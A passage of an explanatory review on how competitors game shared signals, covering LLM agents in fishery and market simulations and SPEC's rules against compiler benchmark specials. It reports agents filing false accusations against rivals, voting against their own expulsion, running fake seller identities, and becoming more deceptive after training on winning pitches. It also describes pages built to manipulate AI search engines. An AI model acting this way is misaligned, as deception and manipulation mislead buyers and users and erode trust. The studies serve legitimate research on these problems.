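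To find out which part of the design helped, Gupta and colleagues removed imitation, voting or both in runs with three of the models. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. Imitation may have helped little because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most, and in a fishery that is often someone who is overfishing. Sellers who copy the highest-rated competitor run the same risk, and the tool sellers in Tang and colleagues' study did copy one another's claims. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models.

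These runs do not isolate the effect of punishment on LLM agents. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through a simulation, and cooperation then collapsed faster, but the agents in that simulation followed fixed formulas.

Groups can also give a leader part of the work of managing a shared resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In each of six cycles, four candidates with different personalities proposed a policy, and the other agents voted. The winner could report on the catch and lead the discussion, but could not enforce the policy. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten seeds per setting and mostly eight agents, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish in total than groups without leaders, and survived 128.6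 per cent longer.

Part of this gain may come from the makeup of the groups, since the candidates ranged from altruistic to competitive while groups without leaders had only neutral agents. With GPT-4o and honest communication, groups survived 4.5 cycles on average under elected leaders, fewer than the 5.8 under a fixed leader who cared about the group but more than the 1.1 under a fixed competitive leader. Elections helped mainly by keeping out competitive candidates, who often received no votes. Sellers, however, might well elect the candidate who promised the easiest questionnaire.

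### Returning the catch

None of these groups faced an outsider who ignored their norms. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) added one greedy agent to a fishing game with otherwise cooperative agents, and the stock fell to zero within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not prevent the collapse. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the pool improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight seeds. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later worked less well.

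A likely reason is that the fish grow back in proportion to what is left. If the group returns the catch at once, the stock regrows as though the offence had not happened. Expelling the offender prevents the next offence but leaves the lake depleted, and if the catch is returned late, the lake loses a round of growth from those fish.

A marketplace can do something similar by removing the inflated points and recalculating the ranking. This works best before buyers have used the false score. Once a hundred households have hired the wrong company, correcting the score won't fix their boilers or restore their trust in the next score. Voters also need to know who took what. In the fishery, the catch is a known number, but an auditor who suspects that a company gamed its way to a score of 83 has to estimate what it would have scored honestly.

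Two recent Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. This is encouraging for markets where most agents run on such models, but a seller that wants to cheat can choose a different one. Formal enforcement worked across all four model families because it did not depend on how the offender responded to criticism.

### Laws that agents write themselves

Before LLM agents existed, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis (2012) wrote Ostrom's principles as formal rules for software agents that shared a resource. In their simulations, these rules helped the agents' institutions last. But people had written both the rules and the agents' behaviour, so the simulations did not show whether agents would draw up useful rules themselves.

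After each harvest, Rehm's agents discussed the state of the fishery and proposed laws as short Python programs. A checker tried out each law on a copy of the game, and the agents voted on those that passed. Laws approved by a majority ran automatically in every later round. Laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move wealth between members or expel someone. Rehm ran five seeds with each of the eight models, for 40 runs per cell in the table.

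| Supply of fish | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, the success rate was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-made laws. In matched pairs of runs, 12 groups succeeded only with laws and 3 only without. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. When fish were scarce, the laws made almost no difference.

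The agents wrote laws that could have saved the group from scarcity but voted them down. They approved 35 per cent of proposed catch caps, but only 1.6 per cent of laws whose trial run identified a member to be expelled. Rehm then held new votes on variants of a single law. It received support on 8 per cent of ballots when the trial run showed at once who would have to leave, and on 55 per cent when the expulsion would take effect in a later crisis. A difference remained even when voters were shown the full program.

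Self-interest also influenced the agents. Those based on Qwen 3.5 122B supported their own expulsion laws 85 per cent of the time when the trial run identified another agent for removal, but 3 per cent of the time when it identified them. These preferences are not very stable, however, since adding a single sentence could raise the share of agents that accepted their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

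Sellers' agents might likewise find it easier to agree on penalties before anyone is accused. A marketplace could have them vote on the exclusion rule when it sets up the score, rather than on a particular company later. But a change to the score's formula may also harm sellers whom no summary names, and agents might approve it for the same reason, without considering who would lose. In Rehm's scarce fishery, expulsion served to reduce the number who needed food, and voters may be less lenient towards a cheat.

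In the scarce fishery, letting the agents reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, because they proposed and approved more expulsions. Adding a common treasury of 100 units instead also raised the rate to 27.5 per cent, but the agents hardly ever proposed expelling anyone, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without the others' approval raised the rate only to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The treasury result suggests that a fund to compensate sellers for losses from a stricter score, similar to the bonus club that Fleckinger and colleagues propose, might make reform easier to pass.

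### When the record can be wrong

In nearly all these games, the stock is an exact number that the agents can look up, and the computer records every catch. Agents' information about each other varies more. In the energy experiment, agents could not see the others' withdrawals, and in the work of Willis and colleagues, they saw only how many had cooperated. None of the experiments added random errors to the measurements, as Ambrus and Greiner did with people, or made the stock appear to grow while it shrank, as a gamed score can rise while the thing it measures gets worse.

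In a game designed by Faulkner and colleagues, only the leader saw the true catches and remaining stock after a harvest, and the other agents relied on the leader's report until the figures became available in later cycles. In half the simulations, the prompt allowed agents to mislead each other in public statements. With GPT-4o, average survival under this prompt fell from 3.9 to 1.8 cycles when most candidates were self-interested, but rose from 3.9 to 4.6 when the set of candidates was balanced. Each setting had ten runs, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that false reports do most damage when few honest candidates are available.

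*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, because agents in its experiment could make false accusations. The experiment compared a fishery of 4 to 20 agents with two markets of 16 to 64 agents. In one market, agents advertised products on social media and earned votes from simulated users. In the other, chatbots competed for users' preference. Half the agents in each setting were "bad". One version of the bad agents was a model trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest mechanism a single report was enough to remove the accused agent.

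In both markets, the bad agents filed many false reports, and the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, bad agents reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A seller gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fisher gains from the removal of an agent that overfishes, so even a selfish fisher has reason to report accurately.

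Sellers that share a score have an incentive to remove those who game it, because that protects the score's credibility, but also to remove honest rivals, because that frees up the rivals' orders. Peer monitoring is therefore probably less reliable among sellers than it appears in fisheries.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways of handling reports, with eight seeds per setting. The table covers the bad agents that came from harmful training and shows how well each mechanism removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

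| What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| It also removes the reporter if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

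Removing failed reporters backfired among the chatbots because good agents sometimes made honest mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt's last mechanism is milder, since a false report only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports. After v confirmed and f rejected reports, an agent's weight is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

The constant k sets how much more a false report counts than a true one. A new agent starts with a weight of 0.67, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. If k is 3, an agent with five confirmed and five rejected reports has a weight of 7/53, or 0.13, and would have to report a rival six times to trigger a check without reports from other agents. If every report counted equally, its weight would be 0.54. The version with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, but other mechanisms beat it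 in some of them.

This is a form of graduated sanction against false accusers, and one of the more promising results for a shared score. But the checker could read the posts and chatbot replies, where a deceptive claim is often visible. A questionnaire that arrives an hour after the visit contains nothing false, so to recognise it as gaming, the checker would need to know when other sellers send theirs and how often the boilers fail later.

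The formula also assumes that agents keep their identities. An agent whose weight has fallen to 0.13 could return to 0.67 by registering under a new name. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, notes that some agents have no memory from one session to the next, so a past penalty may not influence them. It therefore proposes combining penalties with technical limits on what an offender can do, and notifying the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and correct the fault.

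## Experiments in which competitors game the signal that buyers rely on

In another group of experiments, competitors degrade a signal that buyers need to choose among them, much as the agents in the fishing games used up a stock of fish. An early experiment tested AI search engines, which read a handful of web pages and then recommend a product. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, built pages for invented cameras and books, some containing text meant to sway the engine, and asked two commercial engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for a recommendation.

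Bing recommended two similar invented cameras every time when neither camera's page was designed to manipulate it. When one page was, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, so the manipulation worked by taking recommendations away from the rival. When the invented cameras competed with real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, manipulation raised their recommendation rate from 34 to 59 per cent, about the same as the real cameras' rate.

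The researchers then had four pages compete and varied how many of them manipulated the engine. Another page could raise its own recommendation rate by joining in, no matter how many already did it. But when all four manipulated the engines, the engines recommended each page less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained manipulation.

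This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The following figures are invented but have the same pattern. A hundred shoppers ask the engine for a camera. It is three times as likely to pick a manipulated page as an honest one, and each manipulated page leaves 15 more shoppers without an answer.

| Other pages that manipulate | Buyers for a page that refrains | Buyers for a page that manipulates |
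|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 14.2 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 10 |

Manipulating pays in every row, yet all four pages end up with 10 buyers each instead of 25, and 60 shoppers get no recommendation.

The setting was somewhat artificial. The test pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so in most tests the researchers told the engines to look on their website. The exact rates are also out of date, because the researchers reported the weakness to the affected companies in March 2024 and Microsoft began to build further protections.

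### When competitors can keep a truce

Companies that compete repeatedly have more to lose from starting such a fight. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two companies that share a market worth 1 in every round. Manipulation costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one company succeeds, it takes the whole market, but if both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because users trust the engine less.

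Suppose that p is 0.9, c is 0.02 and β is 0.2. Each company earns 0.5 if both refrain and about 0.16 if both manipulate. If only one does, it earns 0.93 and the other 0.05. Both companies follow a trigger strategy: once either manipulates, both do so forever. Whether the threat works depends on their patience δ, which is how much a company values a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. The truce holds if

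δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

which comes to 0.56 here. A company that values next round's profit at less than 56 per cent of this round's would break the truce.

An obvious defence is to make manipulation fail more often, but this can backfire. With the other figures unchanged, the formula gives:

| Success rate of manipulation | Patience needed for a truce |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.66 |
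| 30% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.19 |

Two companies with a patience of 0.6 would keep the truce if 90 per cent of manipulation attempts succeeded. If the engine's owner installed a filter that cut the success rate to 50 or 30 per cent, they would start to manipulate, and only a much better filter would stop them again. The threat of mutual manipulation sustains the truce, and a mediocre filter weakens that threat more than it weakens the temptation to cheat. Halving the success rate halves the temptation but cuts the expected damage from mutual manipulation to a quarter, because that damage occurs only when both attempts succeed.

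Hu also finds that a cap on the success rate may have no effect if companies can choose how strong an attack to make. At a patience of 0.6, the most profitable success rate in this example is about 42 per cent, so a cap of 50 per cent would not affect anyone. This result is less convincing because the model gives both companies the same success rate, which in effect assumes that a company that chooses a mild attack will face an equally mild one.

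In the model, raising the cost of manipulation always helps, and a cost that recurs every round helps more than a one-off cost. Milder punishment helps much less than the threat of permanent punishment. If the other company retaliates only once for each offence, the patience needed rises from 0.56 to 0.96.

The truce is also much harder to keep in a large group. Hu's formula for many players gives every manipulator a winner's share, even those whose attempts fail, so the shares add up to more than the whole market. With this corrected and the cost held at 4 per cent of a company's fair share, the patience needed rises to 0.82 for four companies and above 0.99 for a hundred. The first company to break a truce doesn't have to split the gains with anyone, which weakens Hu's argument that cooperation becomes easier when many attackers have to share them.

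All of this assumes that each company sees exactly what the others did. In practice, as Hu acknowledges, companies see only rankings, citations and visits, and this uncertainty would make a truce harder to keep.

### Whether the dilemma persists on newer systems

Later experiments mostly study a milder practice, in which sellers rewrite their pages to appeal to AI models without attacking them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2025) tested nine such methods, including adding statistics and using simpler language, on six kinds of content. With GPT-4o-mini as the engine, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and content type improved a page's position significantly, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best method moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, while putting a product's page first in the material the model read moved it up by 2.77.

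The gains from the two best methods shrank towards zero as the share of sellers using them rose to 100 per cent. Puerto and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game, unlike the dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found. However, they measured gains in rank, and one page can move up only if another moves down. They therefore could not have detected a loss that all sellers or their customers share, such as money wasted on rewriting or worse recommendations.

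By 2026, rewriting had become more effective. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a visibility score that averages about 20 when five untouched pages compete. On one engine, an unchanged page's score fell from 20.03 to 17.99 when its rivals rewrote theirs. Once 80 per cent of pages had been optimised, any single tactic left a page below its starting level. The researchers then trained a model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of 15 tactics. This raised a page's score to 32.6 when no rival had rewritten its page, and the score fell more slowly as rivals began rewriting. If rivals bought the same tool, the five pages would presumably share the same total visibility as before, at a higher cost.

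Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a much stronger effect when sellers invented evidence. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from fictional brands. Some of the fictional brands added authoritative claims, such as results from clinical trials that never took place.

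| Invented brands making false claims | Known brand's share of recommendations | Share of each brand making claims | Share of each other invented brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

An invented brand that stayed honest was never recommended, so each had a reason to join in. Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma, but that does not quite fit the nine brands, which each rose from nothing to 0.7 per cent. They are worse off only if the claims cost them more than that small gain, for instance through a regulator's fine.

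The loss of information is clearer. In a separate test, one false claim was worth as much as an advantage of 0.17 stars in customer ratings, so it could lead the models to choose a slightly worse product over a better one. When all nine brands made such claims, the models mostly went back to choosing the brand they knew. A brand with a real clinical trial would probably have had trouble standing out.

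On newer systems, then, sellers still have a private incentive to manipulate wherever manipulation works, and each seller's gain still shrinks as others do the same. There is less evidence that everyone ends up worse off. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports with moderate confidence that wide adoption erodes individual gains, and notes that few studies examine the real web. Few experiments measure how well buyers choose. Tang and colleagues measured this in their tool markets, where buyers' success collapsed with only one of the five models.

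### Agents trained to win

In these experiments, people chose the tactics or told a model to compete. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether agents learn to deceive simply from training on winning messages. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

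The table gives the results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the trained model did no better than the untrained one. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Contest | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
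| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 per cent, but from a low base. Llama's disinformation fell, although its posts also became more popular.

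Deception explains little of the improvement in sales. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of its pitches flagged as deceptive rose by only 0.3 points, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. People also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. An auditor who looked only for false statements would miss most of what raised the win rate.

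El and Zou mostly measured how much better trained agents did than untrained ones. If every seller trained its agent equally well, each would return to a win rate of 50 per cent, but the extra false claims would remain.

### One seller under many names

A seller can also mislead buyers by pretending to be several sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all LLM agents, over 50 rounds. A single dishonest agent ran three, six or nine seller identities. It sold only cars in poor condition, advertised them as better, and wrote in a different style under each name.

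After a purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down, and a seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of its false identities fell below 0.3, the dishonest agent dropped that identity and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. The new identity looked the same as an honest newcomer. Any registry of AI agents has to deal with this problem if new identities are easy to create.

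The buyers resisted the deception fairly well. With three false identities, the dishonest agent received less than 5 per cent of all revenue, whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. With nine, it controlled three-quarters of the sellers but received only 10 to 17 per cent of revenue. Bids fell from about ten per round with three false identities to six with nine, as buyers rejected more offers. It is unclear how much of this fall came from distrust, because the false identities replaced honest sellers, leaving only three.

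The reputation scores kept much of their value as a signal. Honest sellers stayed close to a perfect score, while the false identities sank to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. Instructing buyers to compare price, description and reputation reduced the dishonest agent's share of revenue by about 30 per cent when it ran six identities. The gap in scores might be smaller in a real market, because only agents that had bought a car could vote in the simulation, so the dishonest agent could not praise itself or vote its competitors down.

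### Rules that agents make for a shared signal

None of the experiments reviewed here let agents make their own rules to protect a shared metric. Rehm's agents wrote laws, but the laws governed a fishery whose stock the agents could look up. In Ye and Steinhardt's markets, agents could report each other, but the researchers had designed the system for handling reports.

A second market in Agent Bazaar tested restraint imposed by the researchers. Five firms sold the same product and tended to undercut each other until they went bankrupt. Karten and colleagues told some or all of them to keep their prices above cost whatever the others did. When each customer compared three firms and the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the bankruptcy rate was 87 per cent when no firm had this instruction, above 80 per cent when three had it, and 7 per cent when all five had it. When customers compared all five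 firms, more than 65 per cent went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had the instruction. Voluntary restraint by some sellers may therefore do little for a shared score, particularly where buyers' agents can compare every seller at once.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to build by combining existing designs. Sellers in a market like Tang and colleagues', where the researchers know each tool's real quality, could propose and vote on rules for tool descriptions, as Rehm's agents did for catches. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends that researchers randomly vary how many competitors optimise their pages and measure how well informed users end up. This experiment would also need to measure how well informed buyers end up, because sellers might vote for rules that raise their own profits without helping buyers choose better.

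## Field record: computer makers who police their own benchmark

Computer makers have long written and enforced the rules for a metric on which their own sales depend, which the agents in those experiments could not do. The metric, SPEC CPU, is a set of programs that tests processor speed, and server buyers use it to compare products. Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems, Apollo and MIPS founded its publisher, the non-profit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), in 1988 at the urging of a trade newspaper. SPEC (2026) lists eleven companies on the committee in charge of the benchmark, including AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. These companies choose the test programs, run them on their own products and review each other's results.

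The programs come from real use, and the 2026 edition includes a chess engine, a Python interpreter and a simulator of ocean currents. For each program, the tester divides a reference machine's time by the new machine's time, so a machine that finishes in a twelfth of the reference time scores 12. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. If one program out of ten runs twice as fast, the overall score rises by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7 per cent. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *SPEC CPU* that a run counts only if the program gives the right answer, which rules out the crudest shortcuts.

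SPEC distributes the programs as source code, which the tester must turn into machine instructions with a compiler. The score therefore depends on compilers as much as on processors, as ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* explains. Some processor makers write their own compilers, and they can game the score by including a shortcut that works for a SPEC program and for hardly anything else.

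In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, committee chair Silber-Chaussumier writes that members see fair benchmarks as far more valuable to their companies than skewed results. That is probably true of the companies as a group, but Hardin's arithmetic still applies to each one, since a company that skews its own score gets the extra sales and shares the loss of credibility with ten others. SPEC therefore relies on rules as well as goodwill.

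### What counts as a benchmark special

SPEC calls a forbidden shortcut a "benchmark special". In the rules for the 2026 edition, SPEC defines this as a way to improve performance tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. This is very close to gaming as defined for the heating market, because a special raises the score without making the computer better at its owner's work.

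The definition alone would leave room for dispute. Compiler makers study the benchmarks legitimately, and a technique they discover while working on SPEC's file compression program may speed up every other compression program too. SPEC therefore added four tests, labelled A to D.

Test A identifies a special. It is enough to show one of three things:

- The compiler recognises the benchmark, for example by its name or its location on the disk.
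- The compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source code, input or output.
- The method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

To clear a method under Test B, its defenders have to show that the method takes effect in at least one independently written, real-world program and makes that program more than 1.75 per cent faster. They compare the median of ten runs with the method switched on against the median with it switched off. If the median is 100 seconds with the method off, it has to be below about 98.3 seconds with the method on.

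| Has somebody shown A? | Has somebody shown B? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The method is a special |
| No | Yes | The method is allowed |
| Yes | Yes | The committee weighs C and D |
| No | No | The committee weighs C and D |

Tests C and D list indications that call for judgement. Under C, preconditions count against a method if they are so specific that ordinary programs would hardly ever meet them. Under D, a method has a stronger case if it helps clearly different pieces of code or if a community-run compiler has adopted it. A gain of more than 1.75 per cent in an artificial test program also counts in the method's favour, but less than the same gain in a real program. Nobody may alter a real program to resemble a SPEC benchmark, and SPEC must be able to inspect the source code and inputs of every program offered as evidence.

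One weakness of test B is that a single program is enough, and a compiler maker has thousands to choose from. Suppose a useless method changes a program's measured speed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7 per cent. It has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing the threshold on any one program, but about a 70 per cent chance of passing on at least one of 200. SPEC can expose such luck by repeating the test. A method that makes a SPEC benchmark 50 per cent faster and really does make one obscure program 2 per cent faster would be a harder case. It would pass test B, and the committee would have to rely on test A or on its right to review edge cases.

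Still, a measurable standard has an advantage among competitors. A chip maker might want to outlaw a rival's genuine improvement, just as bad agents reported honest rivals in Ye and Steinhardt's markets. Test B gives the rival a defence that doesn't depend on the committee's goodwill.

SPEC also allows some tuning that comes close to gaming. Testers may try as many combinations of compiler settings as they like and submit the best. To limit the effect, SPEC requires every tester to report a "base" score, for which all programs in a suite use the same set of optimisations. Testers may add a "peak" score, with settings chosen separately for each program. Buyers can thus see from the base score what a machine achieves without an expert adjusting every program.

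### How competitors review and punish each other

Before a result appears on SPEC's website, the committee reviews it, typically for two weeks. According to the policies of SPEC (2024), the chair assigns each result a primary reviewer, who should not work for a company that supplied technology affecting the score. If no such reviewer is available, the chair should assign additional reviewers. All other committee members may also comment, ask for a correction, hold a result back until they get answers, or propose rejecting it, which requires a vote. A company that loses the vote can appeal to the steering committee, which oversees several benchmark committees, and then to SPEC's board of directors.

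If the committee finds a violation after publication, SPEC keeps the page online but replaces every score on it with "NC", for non-compliant, and states the reason at the top. The company may add a note, in wording the committee approves, explaining how it fixed the problem. The appeals procedure is written for results still under review. If a company disputes a finding about a published result, the policy provides only for a new review.

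Companies may also publish scores elsewhere without any review. Any SPEC member can then demand the complete files from the run. The company must supply them within ten working days, and they become public. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1,000. A competitor learns from the files that this took 50 chips, and can publicly point out that its own machine scored 999 with 25. The competitor monitors at its own expense because it expects to gain from what it finds.

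Most of this fits Ostrom's design principles well, although each arrangement has its limits.

| Ostrom's principle | What SPEC does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The licence binds everyone who publishes a score, and affiliated companies share one vote on the steering committee | Results published elsewhere may never undergo review |
| Rules that fit | Voting members have to contribute work, with 48 hours a month as the recommended minimum | Large companies can spare the staff more easily |
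| A say for those affected | Committee members vote on rules and results | All eleven companies on the CPU committee sell computers, chips or chip designs |
| Monitoring | Two-week review, a reviewer without a stake, files on demand | No independent auditors |
| Graduated sanctions | A correction, then a held result, then "NC" | The steps follow the seriousness of the fault, not the offender's record |
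| Settlement of disputes | A vote, then two levels of appeal | The judges may be competitors |
| Freedom to organise | The industry runs SPEC as a private association | Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on |
| Nested layers | Committees work under a steering committee and a board | Higher levels hear a case only if someone takes it there |

The duty to contribute work addresses free-riding, the second problem of every commons. To earn a vote, a company has to fix bugs, test programs, review results or write documentation. Submitting results for its own products doesn't count, and it loses the vote if it misses two meetings in a row.

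SPEC states that it has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest. It relies instead on reproducibility, so a published result must describe the machine, the software and all relevant settings, and customers must be able to buy the components. A competitor who doubts a result can build the same machine and run the same test. A seller of heating repairs could not check a rival's customer benefit score this way, because nobody can repeat the visit.

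So much disclosure also makes new techniques easy to copy. SPEC asks members not to use a new optimisation they find in a competitor's submission until that submission has been reviewed. This protects the inventor for a couple of weeks, but if the reviewers miss a bad trick, it could spread soon afterwards.

### The Intel ruling

In early 2024, SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 published results from the 2017 edition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The testers had all used certain versions of Intel's compiler. SPEC had ruled that the compiler contained an optimisation that used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up a single program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC announced that it would publish no more results that used the optimisation.

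The journalist Michael Larabel estimated that the shortcut could have raised scores by 9 per cent in the integer suite that times single tasks and by about 4 per cent in the one that measures throughput (Morphy, *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*). Xalancbmk is one of ten programs in each suite, so to raise the overall scores this much it would have had to run about 2.4 times as fast in the first (1.09^10) and 1.5 times as fast in the second (1.04^10). SPEC (2023) first published one of the results with the note in April 2023, a throughput score of 282 for an xFusion server. If the shortcut inflated that score by 4 per cent, the server would have scored about 271 without it.

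ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* makes the anomaly easy to see. It compares a server tested with the offending compiler to one with a newer, slightly faster Intel processor and a compiler without the shortcut. The newer server was faster in nine of the ten programs but clearly slower in xalancbmk.

The shortcut stayed in published results for a long time. The xFusion server's compiler dates from March 2022, and the copy of its result with SPEC's note dates from 29 January 2024, more than 22 months later. By then Intel had removed the optimisation from newer versions. ServeTheHome suspects someone discovered it well before SPEC published the notes, and Morphy attributes the discovery to an internal audit by SPEC, so the committee may have known before the public did.

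Peer review therefore let the same shortcut through more than 2,600 times. A likely reason is that reviewers saw the compiler's settings and the running times, which were in order, but not how the compiler worked. Server makers such as xFusion, Dell and HPE had submitted results with it and may not have known about the shortcut either. An outside auditor could have found the shortcut without access to Intel's code by testing the compiler on a slightly altered version of xalancbmk. Most of the extra speed would probably have disappeared, because the shortcut depended on SPEC's own code and data.

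The sanction was also milder than SPEC's policy allows. SPEC did not replace the xFusion score with "NC", although headlines called the results invalid. The page still shows 282, with the ruling in the technical notes and a remark that the result remains for historical reference. This spared server makers who may have been innocent, but it did little to deter the next compiler maker. The ruling came after most of the affected processors had been on sale for some time, and Intel lost only an optimisation it had already given up, though the bad publicity may have been a larger penalty.

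Under the earlier rules, an optimisation had to benefit a wider class of programs than SPEC's own, but how much wider was open to argument. The 2026 rules settle much of that question. The third part of test A, on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark, would probably cover the Intel shortcut, which relied on prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data. Intel could now respond under test B by showing that the method helps another program, and the committee would then have to weigh tests C and D. The new tests make suspicious optimisations easier to judge, but finding them is still as hard as before, because SPEC has no auditors and the right to inspect source code covers the programs used as evidence, not the compiler.

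### Replacing a worn benchmark

SPEC's other remedy is to replace the metric. It released the 2026 edition on 5 May 2026. Starting three months later, anyone who submitted results from the 2017 edition also had to submit 2026 results for the same machine. SPEC retired the 2017 edition on 17 November. Companies may still publish new 2017 scores on their own, but they must state plainly that the benchmark is retired.

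Xalancbmk is not in the new edition. SPEC gives only general reasons for dropping programs, such as code that it could not update or programs that added little information, so the Intel case may not be the reason. Madhav and colleagues do, however, acknowledge that critics had faulted earlier editions for including programs open to non-portable optimisations. A single program also has less effect on the new edition's score. The suite in which the shortcut raised the score by 9 per cent has grown from ten programs to thirteen, so the same shortcut would now raise it by about 7 per cent.

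A benchmark can become less useful over time even if nobody cheats. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* ran the 2026 edition on three computers with an older and a newer version of LLVM, an open-source compiler. With the newer version, one program, which searches encrypted data, ran 63 per cent faster on the Intel machine, 90 per cent on the AMD machine and 129 per cent on the Nvidia machine. It is one of fourteen programs in its suite, so on the Intel machine it could account for about 3.6 percentage points of an overall gain of 4 per cent. ServeTheHome could not tell which change in the compiler was responsible, but notes that nearly every edition has had one program like this. A buyer who compares scores from different years may therefore mistake compiler improvements for faster hardware.

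Renewing the benchmark is slow and expensive. SPEC began searching for new programs in 2020 and offered up to $9,000 to outsiders whose programs it adopted. The committee examined more than 70 applications and kept 38, which it turned into 52 benchmarks. It had to remove anything that might make a run unrepeatable, such as hardware-generated random numbers, and test the programs on many combinations of processor, operating system and compiler. Nine years passed between the two editions, while the Intel shortcut needed only one new compiler version.

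Scores from a new edition also can't be compared directly with older ones. SPEC offers no formula for converting between them and describes their correlation as far from perfect. Some of this difference is intended, since a new test that ranked every machine exactly as before would have added nothing. But a marketplace that replaced its customer benefit score would have the same problem, and honest sellers who had spent years building a good record would have to start again.

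### AI benchmarks with and without such rules

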